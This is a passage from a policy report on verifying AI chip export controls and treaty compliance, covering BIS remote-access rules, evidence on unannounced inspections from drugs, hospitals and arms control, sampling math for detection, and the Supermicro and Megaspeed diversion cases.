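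This means that counting the chips soon stops being enough for an auditor. An auditor who visits in January and June could find the same serial numbers in the same racks, even though the legal position changed in March. The operator has to keep a running total of the computing each group of customers uses, and the auditor has to see it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for restricted customers separate from the rest. That would make the total much easier to check.

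The licence requirement does not apply to computing used only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content for users, as in an online shop. The supplier must still report the arrangement to BIS. A system that also generates text or images does not qualify for this exemption. An auditor could hardly confirm which kind of system is running from invoices or by looking at the racks, because the same chips can run both.

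#### Monthly reports

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a report must include:

- the parties and their ultimate parents;
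- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock code and export classification;
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

This is close to an inventory of new deliveries, and a regulator could add up the quantities to see how many chips each company should have. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, so an inspector who found 5,000 chips in a building could not tell from the reports whether they were the same 5,000 that the supplier had delivered there. The reports also cover only exempt deliveries in five countries, so a US cloud company's purchases elsewhere don't generate them.

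A January 2026 rule on exports of certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires a third-party laboratory to examine the chips before shipment and the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The laboratory can confirm what type of chip left the United States, but someone else has to check where the chip is a year later.

#### How secure the rule is

BIS previously held that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the cloud. It reached this conclusion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale consider it unclear whether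 existing law covers everything in the new rule. If a court decided that it doesn't, the duties on data centre operators would be more at risk than the ordinary controls on shipping chips.

### Does the rule cover the United Arab Emirates?

Law firms describe the rule's reach in the Gulf differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as well, except for deliveries to approved recipients. Katten and WilmerHale mention only the five countries above. The Bureau of Industry and Security's published rule lists the same five, so the UAE is not one of the newly added high-risk destinations.

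Advanced chips for the UAE can still need a licence, but that requirement predates the November rule. Holland & Knight may call it new because the rule rewrote the section of the regulations that contains it. BIS moved the UAE into a more favourable export group in July 2026 but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains. Approved recipients are exempt, including UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have a temporary approval that expires on April 6, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026).

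The control on data centres is separate because it applies worldwide. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would need permission to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even if its owner could import the chips freely.

### Approval in exchange for visits

Until November, US export rules also provided for visits to data centres under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme. This programme lets BIS approve a foreign company once, after which exporters can send it specified goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS opened it to data centres in October 2024. Applicants had to meet physical security and cybersecurity standards in advance, and US officials could carry out on-site reviews. BIS revised this authorisation in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). The November rule abolished the data centre version and most of the framework, but the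 general VEU programme remains.

A data centre in the VEU programme agreed to visits before any dispute arose and could lose its approval if it later refused them. The supplier did not have to threaten to withhold a shipment to get information. But the programme was voluntary, so a data centre with something to hide would not have applied. The November rule covers every foreign data centre that gets the controlled chips, but it relies mostly on records that the data centre keeps about itself. BIS could still make visits a condition of individual licences. That would restore some of the lost access to the data centres that most need checking, because they are the ones that have to apply for licences.

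### End-use checks abroad

BIS also sends its own staff to do end-use checks on exported goods. They may visit before BIS grants a licence, to establish whether the buyer is genuine and suited to receive the goods, or after delivery, to establish whether the goods arrived and are still there. They typically compare the goods with the shipping documents and ask the company how it uses the goods.

An on-site check of chips covers their location and part of the inventory, but not necessarily remote use. An officer could find every chip in a Malaysian data centre where the exporter said it was, while a company in China was using all of them over the internet. To notice this, the officer would also have to see the customer and workload records and know how to read them.

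American officials have no power to enter a building in another country. They need the consent of the host government and, in practice, the company's too. In China, visits go through the commerce ministry, which can delay them or fail to arrange them. BIS has therefore had a policy since October 2022 of penalising companies whose government prevents a check. After 60 days, BIS can begin to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, it can move to put the company on the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply it. The policy may penalise a company for a government decision it could not influence, but at least BIS no longer treats a company it was unable to check like one that passed.

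BIS has few people for this work. In the mid-2020s it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. Together with other embassy staff and agents who travelled from the United States, they completed somewhat more than 1,000 checks in a typical year. These covered all controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security reported that one officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes four of the five countries in the November rule.

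## Do unannounced inspections find more, and how many are needed?

Officials who need a host government's consent to visit a data centre abroad can rarely arrive unannounced. This is a serious weakness if notice lets an operator hide what inspectors are looking for. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and hospitals have tried unannounced inspections, but they rarely chose the sites at random, so good evidence on whether such inspections find more is limited.

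### Medicines made in India and China

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make drugs for the American market, wherever they are. In December 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the FDA almost never announced its inspections in the United States but gave factories abroad up to 12 weeks' notice. A factory can clean up a laboratory and rewrite its test records in that time.

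The FDA had already tried shorter notice in India. From January 2014 to August 2015, it gave factories one business day's notice or less. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in her 2019 book *Bottle of Lies* that the share of inspections with the most serious outcome rose by almost 60%. But the FDA was also watching Indian manufacturers more closely in those years, after a large fraud at the drug company Ranbaxy, so the shorter notice may not explain the whole rise. GAO reported in January 2022 that the FDA ended the experiment partly because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for judging it. The FDA did continue to keep factories out of investigators' visa applications and hotel bookings, which can reveal that a visit is coming.

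The FDA began a better-designed pilot in March 2022. It plans about 250 unannounced and 250 preannounced inspections in India and China, and will compare their costs and findings. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), "unannounced" inspections come with up to 72 hours' notice, sometimes less than one hour, while "preannounced" ones come with at least eight weeks' notice. By May 2024 the FDA had started 110 unannounced inspections, 94 of them in India, but only 32 preannounced ones.

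Even when the pilot is finished, it may not isolate the effect of surprise. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit, whereas it used to send one on most inspections. If it still sends one on preannounced visits, the second investigator could explain any extra findings. The pilot also groups an hour's notice with three days' notice, so it may not show how much notice is too much.

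Some unannounced trips are also wasted. In the first phase in India, investigators arrived at one factory that had gone out of business and another that said it was not ready for inspection. Twice they found a foreign regulator already there. An accurate list of sites prevents some of these wasted trips. About 40% of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 were for factories that were not subject to inspection. The office then began phoning newly registered factories to check their details, and an official told GAO that the share was below 10% in 2019. FDA staff also find unregistered factories while inspecting others, and believe there are many.

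In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating interim results from the pilot, according to Pharma Manufacturing. On May 6, before the pilot had finished, it announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories. It did not say how, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The announcement contains no results from the pilot. The FDA said that it finds serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign firms are told of inspections in advance. That comparison can't show how much more unannounced inspections find, because foreign factories may be worse or the FDA may pick riskier ones to inspect.

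### The choice of sites can look like an effect of surprise

The share of FDA drug inspections that ended in the agency's most serious classification rose from 13% in fiscal year 2019 to 30% in 2021, although the number of such results did not increase, according to GAO. During the pandemic, the FDA postponed most routine visits and made a larger share of the rest to factories with a suspected problem, which probably explains much of the rise.

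Restaurant inspections show how large this effect can be. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) tested FINDER, software that uses web searches and phone locations to identify restaurants that may be making people ill. Inspectors in two American cities judged 52.3% of the restaurants it picked to be unsafe, compared with 22.7% of those inspected routinely. If an authority made unannounced visits only to sites it suspected, and announced all its routine visits, surprise would seem to more than double the rate of findings even if it made no difference.

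A fair comparison of announced and unannounced inspections requires assigning hospitals at random, as Ehlers and colleagues did with 23 Danish public hospitals in a trial published in 2017. Twelve hospitals got an unannounced visit and eleven an announced one. The same nine inspectors, in randomly drawn teams, checked both groups against 113 indicators. The rate of failed checks was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The unannounced visits therefore found no more problems, and the trial was large enough to rule out a big difference.

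The hospitals had volunteered, though, and the inspectors were looking for ordinary lapses in quality, which are hard to fix in a few weeks. The trial gives little evidence about a company that is deliberately hiding something it can move.

### Breast implants and clothing factories

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times in about ten years and gave notice each time. PIP's founder later told police that staff had hidden the evidence before the visits. France's medicines agency discovered the silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

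In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit every manufacturer of medical devices unannounced at least once every three years, for at least a day and with at least two auditors. They could visit an important subcontractor instead if that was likely to be a better check. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, makes unannounced audits compulsory but requires only one every five years. The EU introduced these rules for all manufacturers at once, so we can't measure how much they help by comparing with a similar group without them.

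TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP were announced, and according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, it also never inspected the company's business records during those ten years. Under the Commission's recommendation, certifiers should also compare the amount of approved raw material with the number of finished products. That check might have exposed PIP even on an announced visit, because the company would have had to falsify its accounts as well as hide the barrels. The equivalent at a data centre is to compare the chips in the racks with the manufacturer's sales records.

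Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed thousands of audits of labour conditions at supplier factories, and reported in 2020 that factories improved more when the audits were announced. Managers who know the date may cooperate and fix problems beforehand. They may also just hide violations better, which would look like improvement in the audit reports. The factories did not get notice at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

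Some labour audit schemes use a compromise, the "semi-announced" audit, which can fall on any day within a window of several weeks. A manager can have the wage records ready for the whole window but can't keep underage workers at home that long. Similarly, keeping an escort on call for a month would be much easier for a data centre than filling its racks with borrowed chips for that long.

### Short notice in arms control

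Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that visiting declared buildings is not enough. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre, while Iraq did undeclared nuclear work elsewhere on the same site. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, and more than 140 states have since brought it into force.

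The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside their routine inspections, with at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a site for another inspection, they need to give only two hours' notice to see any other building there, and in exceptional cases even less. States must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so a visa application does not reveal the date of a visit. A state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or meet safety rules, but the IAEA must still be able to establish that nothing undeclared is there.

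For data centres, the two-hour rule would be especially useful on a shared campus. An inspector who came to count chips in one building could ask to see the building next door, and nobody would have time to empty it first. But the protocol forbids the IAEA from using this access "mechanistically or systematically" to check declarations, so a programme of random visits to data centres would need broader rights.

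Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The main steps are:

1. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
2. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at the border or airport.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts to record every vehicle that leaves the site.
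4. Within 36 hours of their arrival, the host takes the inspectors to the edge of the site.
5. Within 108 hours of their arrival, the host must let them in.

The host may therefore have five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry. Recording vehicles partly makes up for this delay, because the host would have to explain a large number of lorries. Inside, the host can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. Most of these measures would suit a data centre with confidential customers.

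No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. States also worry that the accused country will retaliate with a request of its own. Inspections chosen by lottery avoid these problems because no state has to accuse another.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty modeled on arms control. The treaty would stop states from developing AI far more capable than humans and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers, so the rule would cover even small server rooms.

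Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips in these clusters, listing their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until an international body had certified their destruction.

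The transfer rule would make surprise visits more informative. If an inspector found 200 fewer servers than the last register listed, the state would have to show an approval or an emergency notice for their removal. Without the rule, the inspector could not tell a hidden removal from a normal one that would appear in the next update.

The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. This limits how remote a site can be, not how much notice inspectors must give. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, so surprise would matter less at declared sites.

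Challenge inspections could follow elsewhere, but they might be harder to start than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the draft, an Executive Council approves them. Its first members are the United States and China, and all its proactive decisions need consensus, so as worded, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote against it. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

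For checks within one country, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a gentler start, in which auditors first receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. Inspectors could later visit to look for tampering and compare what they find with those reports. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The operator gets no notice of this test, but a slow answer could have an innocent cause.

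### What an operator could change before a visit

Data centre operators have good reasons to want some notice of an inspection. Guards have to check that the inspector is genuine. Visitors need an escort, both for security and because the building contains high-voltage equipment and fire-suppression gas. Tenants may have to open their own cages. Testing a server can interrupt a computation running across thousands of chips.

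The regulator and operators can settle most of this without fixing a date. The regulator can give operators the names and photographs of all its inspectors, and a phone number to confirm that a visit is genuine. Inspectors can take the safety training once a year. Tenants can agree in advance that the operator may open their cages, and tests can wait until a job has saved its progress. With these arrangements in place, a wait of an hour or two at the gate should usually be enough.

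How much extra time helps an operator depends on what it wants to hide. Suppose that two people with a lift need an hour to unplug a server with eight chips and load it onto a lorry. With ten pairs working at any time, day and night, the operator could remove 240 servers a day. These figures are illustrative, and a shortage of lorries or loading bays would slow the work.

| Notice | Chips the crew could remove | What else the operator could change |
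|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 160 | Stop jobs, put away papers, brief staff |
| 24 hours | 1,920 | Swap labels, edit some records |
| 72 hours | 5,760 | Bring in chips from another site to fill the gaps |
| 8 weeks | All of them at most sites | Rewrite records, replace staff, rearrange rooms |

At this pace the crew could empty a site with 10,000 H100s in a little over five days, about the longest delay that the chemical rules allow. With two hours' notice it could remove less than 2% of the chips. Short notice is therefore most useful when inspectors are counting chips, and makes little difference when they are checking that the building exists, since nobody can move a data centre in eight weeks.

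Even an unannounced visit comes too late to catch a forbidden use of the chips, because an operator can stop a computation in minutes, before the inspector gets past the gate. Inspectors therefore need evidence from before the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. To hide a forbidden use, the operator would have to falsify the register as it went along, without knowing which jobs the inspectors would pick.

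### How many sites to visit

An inspectorate that can't visit every site has to choose. Suppose that a company lists $N$ sites, that $M$ of the entries are false, and that an inspector visits $n$ sites chosen at random. If every visit to a misdeclared site reveals the error, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-M}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick $n$ correctly declared sites, divided by the number of ways to pick any $n$ sites. If 4 of 40 sites are misdeclared and inspectors visit 10 at random, the chance that they visit at least one misdeclared site is 70%. The table gives other cases for a list of 40 sites.

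| Sites visited | 1 misdeclared | 2 misdeclared | 4 misdeclared | 8 misdeclared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 24% | 43% | 69% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 70% | 92% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 | 75% | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A few visits are enough to discover widespread cheating, but finding a single false entry takes almost a full inspection. If one of the 40 sites were misdeclared, the inspector would need to visit 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Ten visits without a finding are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because they would miss nine misdeclared sites about 5% of the time.

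Repeating the inspections helps if the errors persist. If the same four sites stay misdeclared and the inspector makes a fresh draw of ten sites from the full list of 40 each year, the chance of having caught at least one rises from 70% after one year to 91% after two and 97% after three. Drawing from all 40 every time is better than working through the list in turn, because the operator of a site that had just been visited could then count on several years without another visit. These figures don't apply to sites missing from the list.

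The FDA's experience gives an idea of the staff required. In fiscal year 2023 it carried out 1,065 drug inspections, enough to visit each of the 4,743 factories and other establishments subject to inspection once every four and a half years on average. In June 2024, 11 of the 16 investigator posts in its India and China offices were vacant, according to GAO.

Long gaps between inspections may reduce compliance. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, led a study of FDA inspections abroad from 2012 to 2022. It linked a longer time since the last inspection to lower compliance, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The FDA visits risky factories more often, which would tend to hide such a link. But the pandemic both disrupted factories and lengthened the gaps, so the gaps may not be the cause.

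### When an inspection misses what is there

The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a false entry, but real inspectors differ widely in how often they find problems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) compared FDA inspectors who had each made at least ten visits in India or China since 2014. Some had found problems in all or nearly all of their inspections. Two others had found none in 24 combined inspections in India, according to New India Abroad. Another had found none in 20 of 23 inspections in China, but had found problems in almost half of their US inspections. The FDA did not assign inspectors to factories at random, so some may have visited better ones, but differences this large suggest that some inspectors missed many problems.

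If each visit to a misdeclared site has a 50% chance of revealing the error, the 70% in the example above falls to 42%.

The same problem arises when an inspector tests servers inside a site. Let $p$ be the share of fake servers, for instance ones with older chips than their labels claim, and $d$ the chance that the test recognises a fake. If the site has many servers and the inspector tests $n$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is

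$$1 - (1 - pd)^n.$$

If 5% of items are fake, 59 tests give an inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, provided the test recognises every fake it is used on. If the test recognises only one fake in ten, the chance drops to 26%, and the inspector would need 598 tests to get back to 95%.

| Chance that the test recognises a fake | Result of 59 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
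| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 10% | 26% | 598 |

Rare fakes are just as hard to find as well-disguised ones. If someone had replaced 5,000 of the million chips on a campus with fakes, the share would be 0.5%, and even with a perfect test, inspectors would need to check 598 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a fake.

Repeating a test helps only if it misses cheating for a different reason each time. If the operator has altered the software so that every fake chip reports the right serial number, the thousandth test will miss the fakes just as the first did. TÜV Rheinland's eight visits to PIP had this weakness, because staff could hide the same evidence before each one. An inspector who suspects such a trick should change the method, for example by measuring the chip's speed instead of reading its serial number.

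The formulas also show when unannounced visits are worth the extra staff. Suppose an unannounced visit needs two inspectors and an announced one needs only one, so the same staff can make either 10 unannounced visits or 20 announced ones. If 4 of 40 sites are misdeclared and each unannounced visit has an 80% chance of revealing an error if there is one, ten such visits have a 60% chance of catching at least one misdeclared site. Twenty announced visits would do about as well if each had a 40% chance of revealing an error. Unannounced visits are therefore better here only if they more than double the chance of finding an error at a misdeclared site. That seems likely when inspectors are counting chips, because a few days' notice is enough to replace missing ones, but unlikely when they are checking the name on a lease.

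Inspectors can also improve their chances by using tips and other warning signs to choose some of the sites. In the example, where one listed site in ten is misdeclared, a random visit has a 10% chance of picking a misdeclared site. If warning signs raised that chance as much as FINDER did for restaurants, it would be about 23%. Four such visits and six random ones would have roughly an 82% chance of catching at least one false entry, compared with 70% for ten random visits. Choosing all ten sites this way would work even better until operators learned which signs attract inspectors and avoided them. If the four chosen visits then found nothing, the six random ones would still have a 49% chance of catching at least one false entry.

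## Who should inspect, and what keeps an inspection from being deceived?

Even an unannounced inspection of the right site can produce a false count, because the operator may have staged what the inspector sees, or the inspector may not want to look closely. US prosecutors allege that both happened in 2025 during checks on servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

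Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send such servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". No trial has yet tested the charges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the alleged scheme worked like this:

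1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its own name.
2. The defendants and the executives wrote false documents naming Company-1 as the end user, so that the manufacturer would approve the orders.
3. The manufacturer delivered the servers to Company-1, usually by way of Taiwan.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and they went on to China.

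Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department gives a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China. At an illustrative price of $300,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 1,700 servers in a few weeks. News reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers that Company-1 said it was storing. Prosecutors allege that the defendants put out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, including some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. According to Scannell's account of the indictment, Sun photographed and filmed the dummies for one of the auditors, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged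 with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*).

Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared when the US Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the inspection to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officer was deceived.

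Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to three conspiracy counts and to obstruction of justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due in November, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was postponed to March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating with the government. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that somebody staged the dummies, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew.

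### What the inspectors should have tested

If the allegations are true, comparing serial numbers on labels with a list would have proved nothing, because the machines were non-working replicas with real labels. The inspectors needed to switch some machines on and run the inventory tests described earlier, which the replicas would have failed.

A small number of tests would have been enough to detect dummy servers. If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, the first one tested would have failed. If only one in ten was, testing 29 chosen at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

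Testing servers in a warehouse is awkward because one with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and an ordinary storage building can't supply that to many machines at once. The inspectors could instead choose ten boxes, seal them and follow the lorry to a data centre or repair workshop that has enough power, which would take a day or two. Opening a few boxes takes minutes and would expose a crude replica, but it might take a technician to recognise a good one.

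Storage also leaves auditors with less evidence. They can compare the number of chips in a running data centre with its electricity bill, cooling equipment and customers, but servers in boxes have none of these. Inspectors should therefore test a claim that chips are "in storage" more thoroughly than a claim that they are "in use", and ask why anyone would leave thousands of expensive servers switched off while newer chips reduce their value. The reason may be innocent, such as a delayed building, but then there should be a lease and a builder's schedule for it.

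An inspector could also ask for the warehouse's camera recordings from the week before the visit and watch a few hours chosen at random. The operator could delete recordings, but would then have to explain why footage from that week was missing.

Finally, the August audit could have helped the December inspection. If the auditors had put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the machines and given the numbers to the Commerce Department, its officer could have looked for them in December. A dummy with an August seal and a new serial number would have revealed the staging. This would have required the August auditors to be present, and at least one of them allegedly was not.

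### Megaspeed: five checks and no clearance

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware within a short time, and US authorities have been investigating whether it helped chips reach China. The Commerce and Justice departments described the investigation in a joint statement posted on November 17, 2026, which the trade publication MeriTalk summarises. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, it made an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities, during which agents interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation.

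Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases by several companies (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only from the check on June 24 (The Straits Times, *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*). So the two governments had been investigating the same company for months, and at least Singapore did not know it. In February 2026 the Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. Their investigation of the company continues.

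In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman said that the company had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, and that employees who went there that week saw "a small commercial cloud" and "found no evidence of diversion", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. If the dates in the American statement are right, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier, which a reader could hardly have guessed from the October statement. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since a company can cut off a customer under investigation without having found anything wrong.

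By then American officials had noticed, without relying on a visit, that Megaspeed imported more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold, Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025. In early 2026 Indonesian police raided the local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found unopened server racks but no GPUs, according to an unnamed Indonesian official cited in NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), which relied on The Straits Times and Reuters. The official claimed that most of the hardware had probably gone to China. Shipping records show that the subsidiary imported H100s, but where they went afterwards is not publicly known.

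On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, along with six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. American exporters now need a licence to supply them and are unlikely to get one. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and it complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. The department based the listing on a risk of diversion, and no court has found that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

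Five different parties had looked at parts of the company by then, or were about to, and each could answer a different question.

| Check | What it could establish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| US officials in Singapore, June 2025 | What the executive said, and what was at the address | Where servers were that had only passed through Singapore |
| Nvidia's own visits, to October 2025 | That Megaspeed ran a working cloud at the sites visited | Chips at other sites, and who used them remotely |
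| Malaysia's routine visits | Which servers were in the rented data centres that day | What had already left the country |
| Indonesian raid, early 2026 | Reportedly, that no GPUs were at that site | Whether they were elsewhere in Indonesia or abroad |
| Inventory by a US law firm, announced November 2026 | Possibly every chip the company still has | Whether readers can trust an inspector that Megaspeed pays |

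The first row matters most for anyone who wants to rely on an end-use check. The companies under investigation in Singapore had exported their servers through the country to Malaysia without bringing them onto the Singapore market, so an officer at Megaspeed's offices could examine papers and people but could hardly examine the servers. A Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and chips and uses them in rented data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry described its visits there as regular monitoring and denied that they had cleared Megaspeed (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The ministry was right, because a routine visit checks whether the chips in a building match its papers, and a company can pass at every site while other chips are in China.

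To clear a company of diversion, someone has to account for every chip it bought, including those it resold, returned or destroyed. Suppose a company bought 30,000 chips. Inspectors count 12,000 in Malaysia and 6,000 in Indonesia, and the company has papers for 2,000 that it returned as faulty. That leaves 10,000 unexplained. Even the most thorough inspection of the two sites could not account for them, because they are somewhere else.

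The count can also be too high. If the visits are a week apart, the company could show the same 3,000 chips in both countries, and the true number missing would be 13,000. Inspectors can prevent this by counting everywhere on the same day, which takes several teams. A cheaper method is to record each chip's serial number and look for duplicates.

A visit is much better at confirming suspicion than at removing it. Inspectors can prove deception by finding one rack of fake chips, but finding real chips in one rack doesn't show that the others are real.

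### Auditors whom the inspected company pays

Megaspeed's law firm is to take a full inventory of the company's GPUs and independently verify its export control compliance (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The firm may do this well, and it has a reputation to lose. But Megaspeed chose and pays the firm, and there is good evidence from other industries that this arrangement affects what auditors report.

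The best of it comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose its auditor and pay the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and drew 233 of them by lot. For two years, those 233 had audits under new rules:

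- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- a second team went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors, who reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution but had a reason to misreport it when factories hired them.

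Factories with the new audits also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The effect was modest, but it came only from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditor, since the pollution limits stayed the same.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it doesn't show whether random assignment would have worked without repeat checks. It also took place in a market with many factories and many auditors. Far fewer firms know how to audit an AI data centre, and a site's operator could get to know all of them within a few years. Still, the trial was large and randomised, and Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

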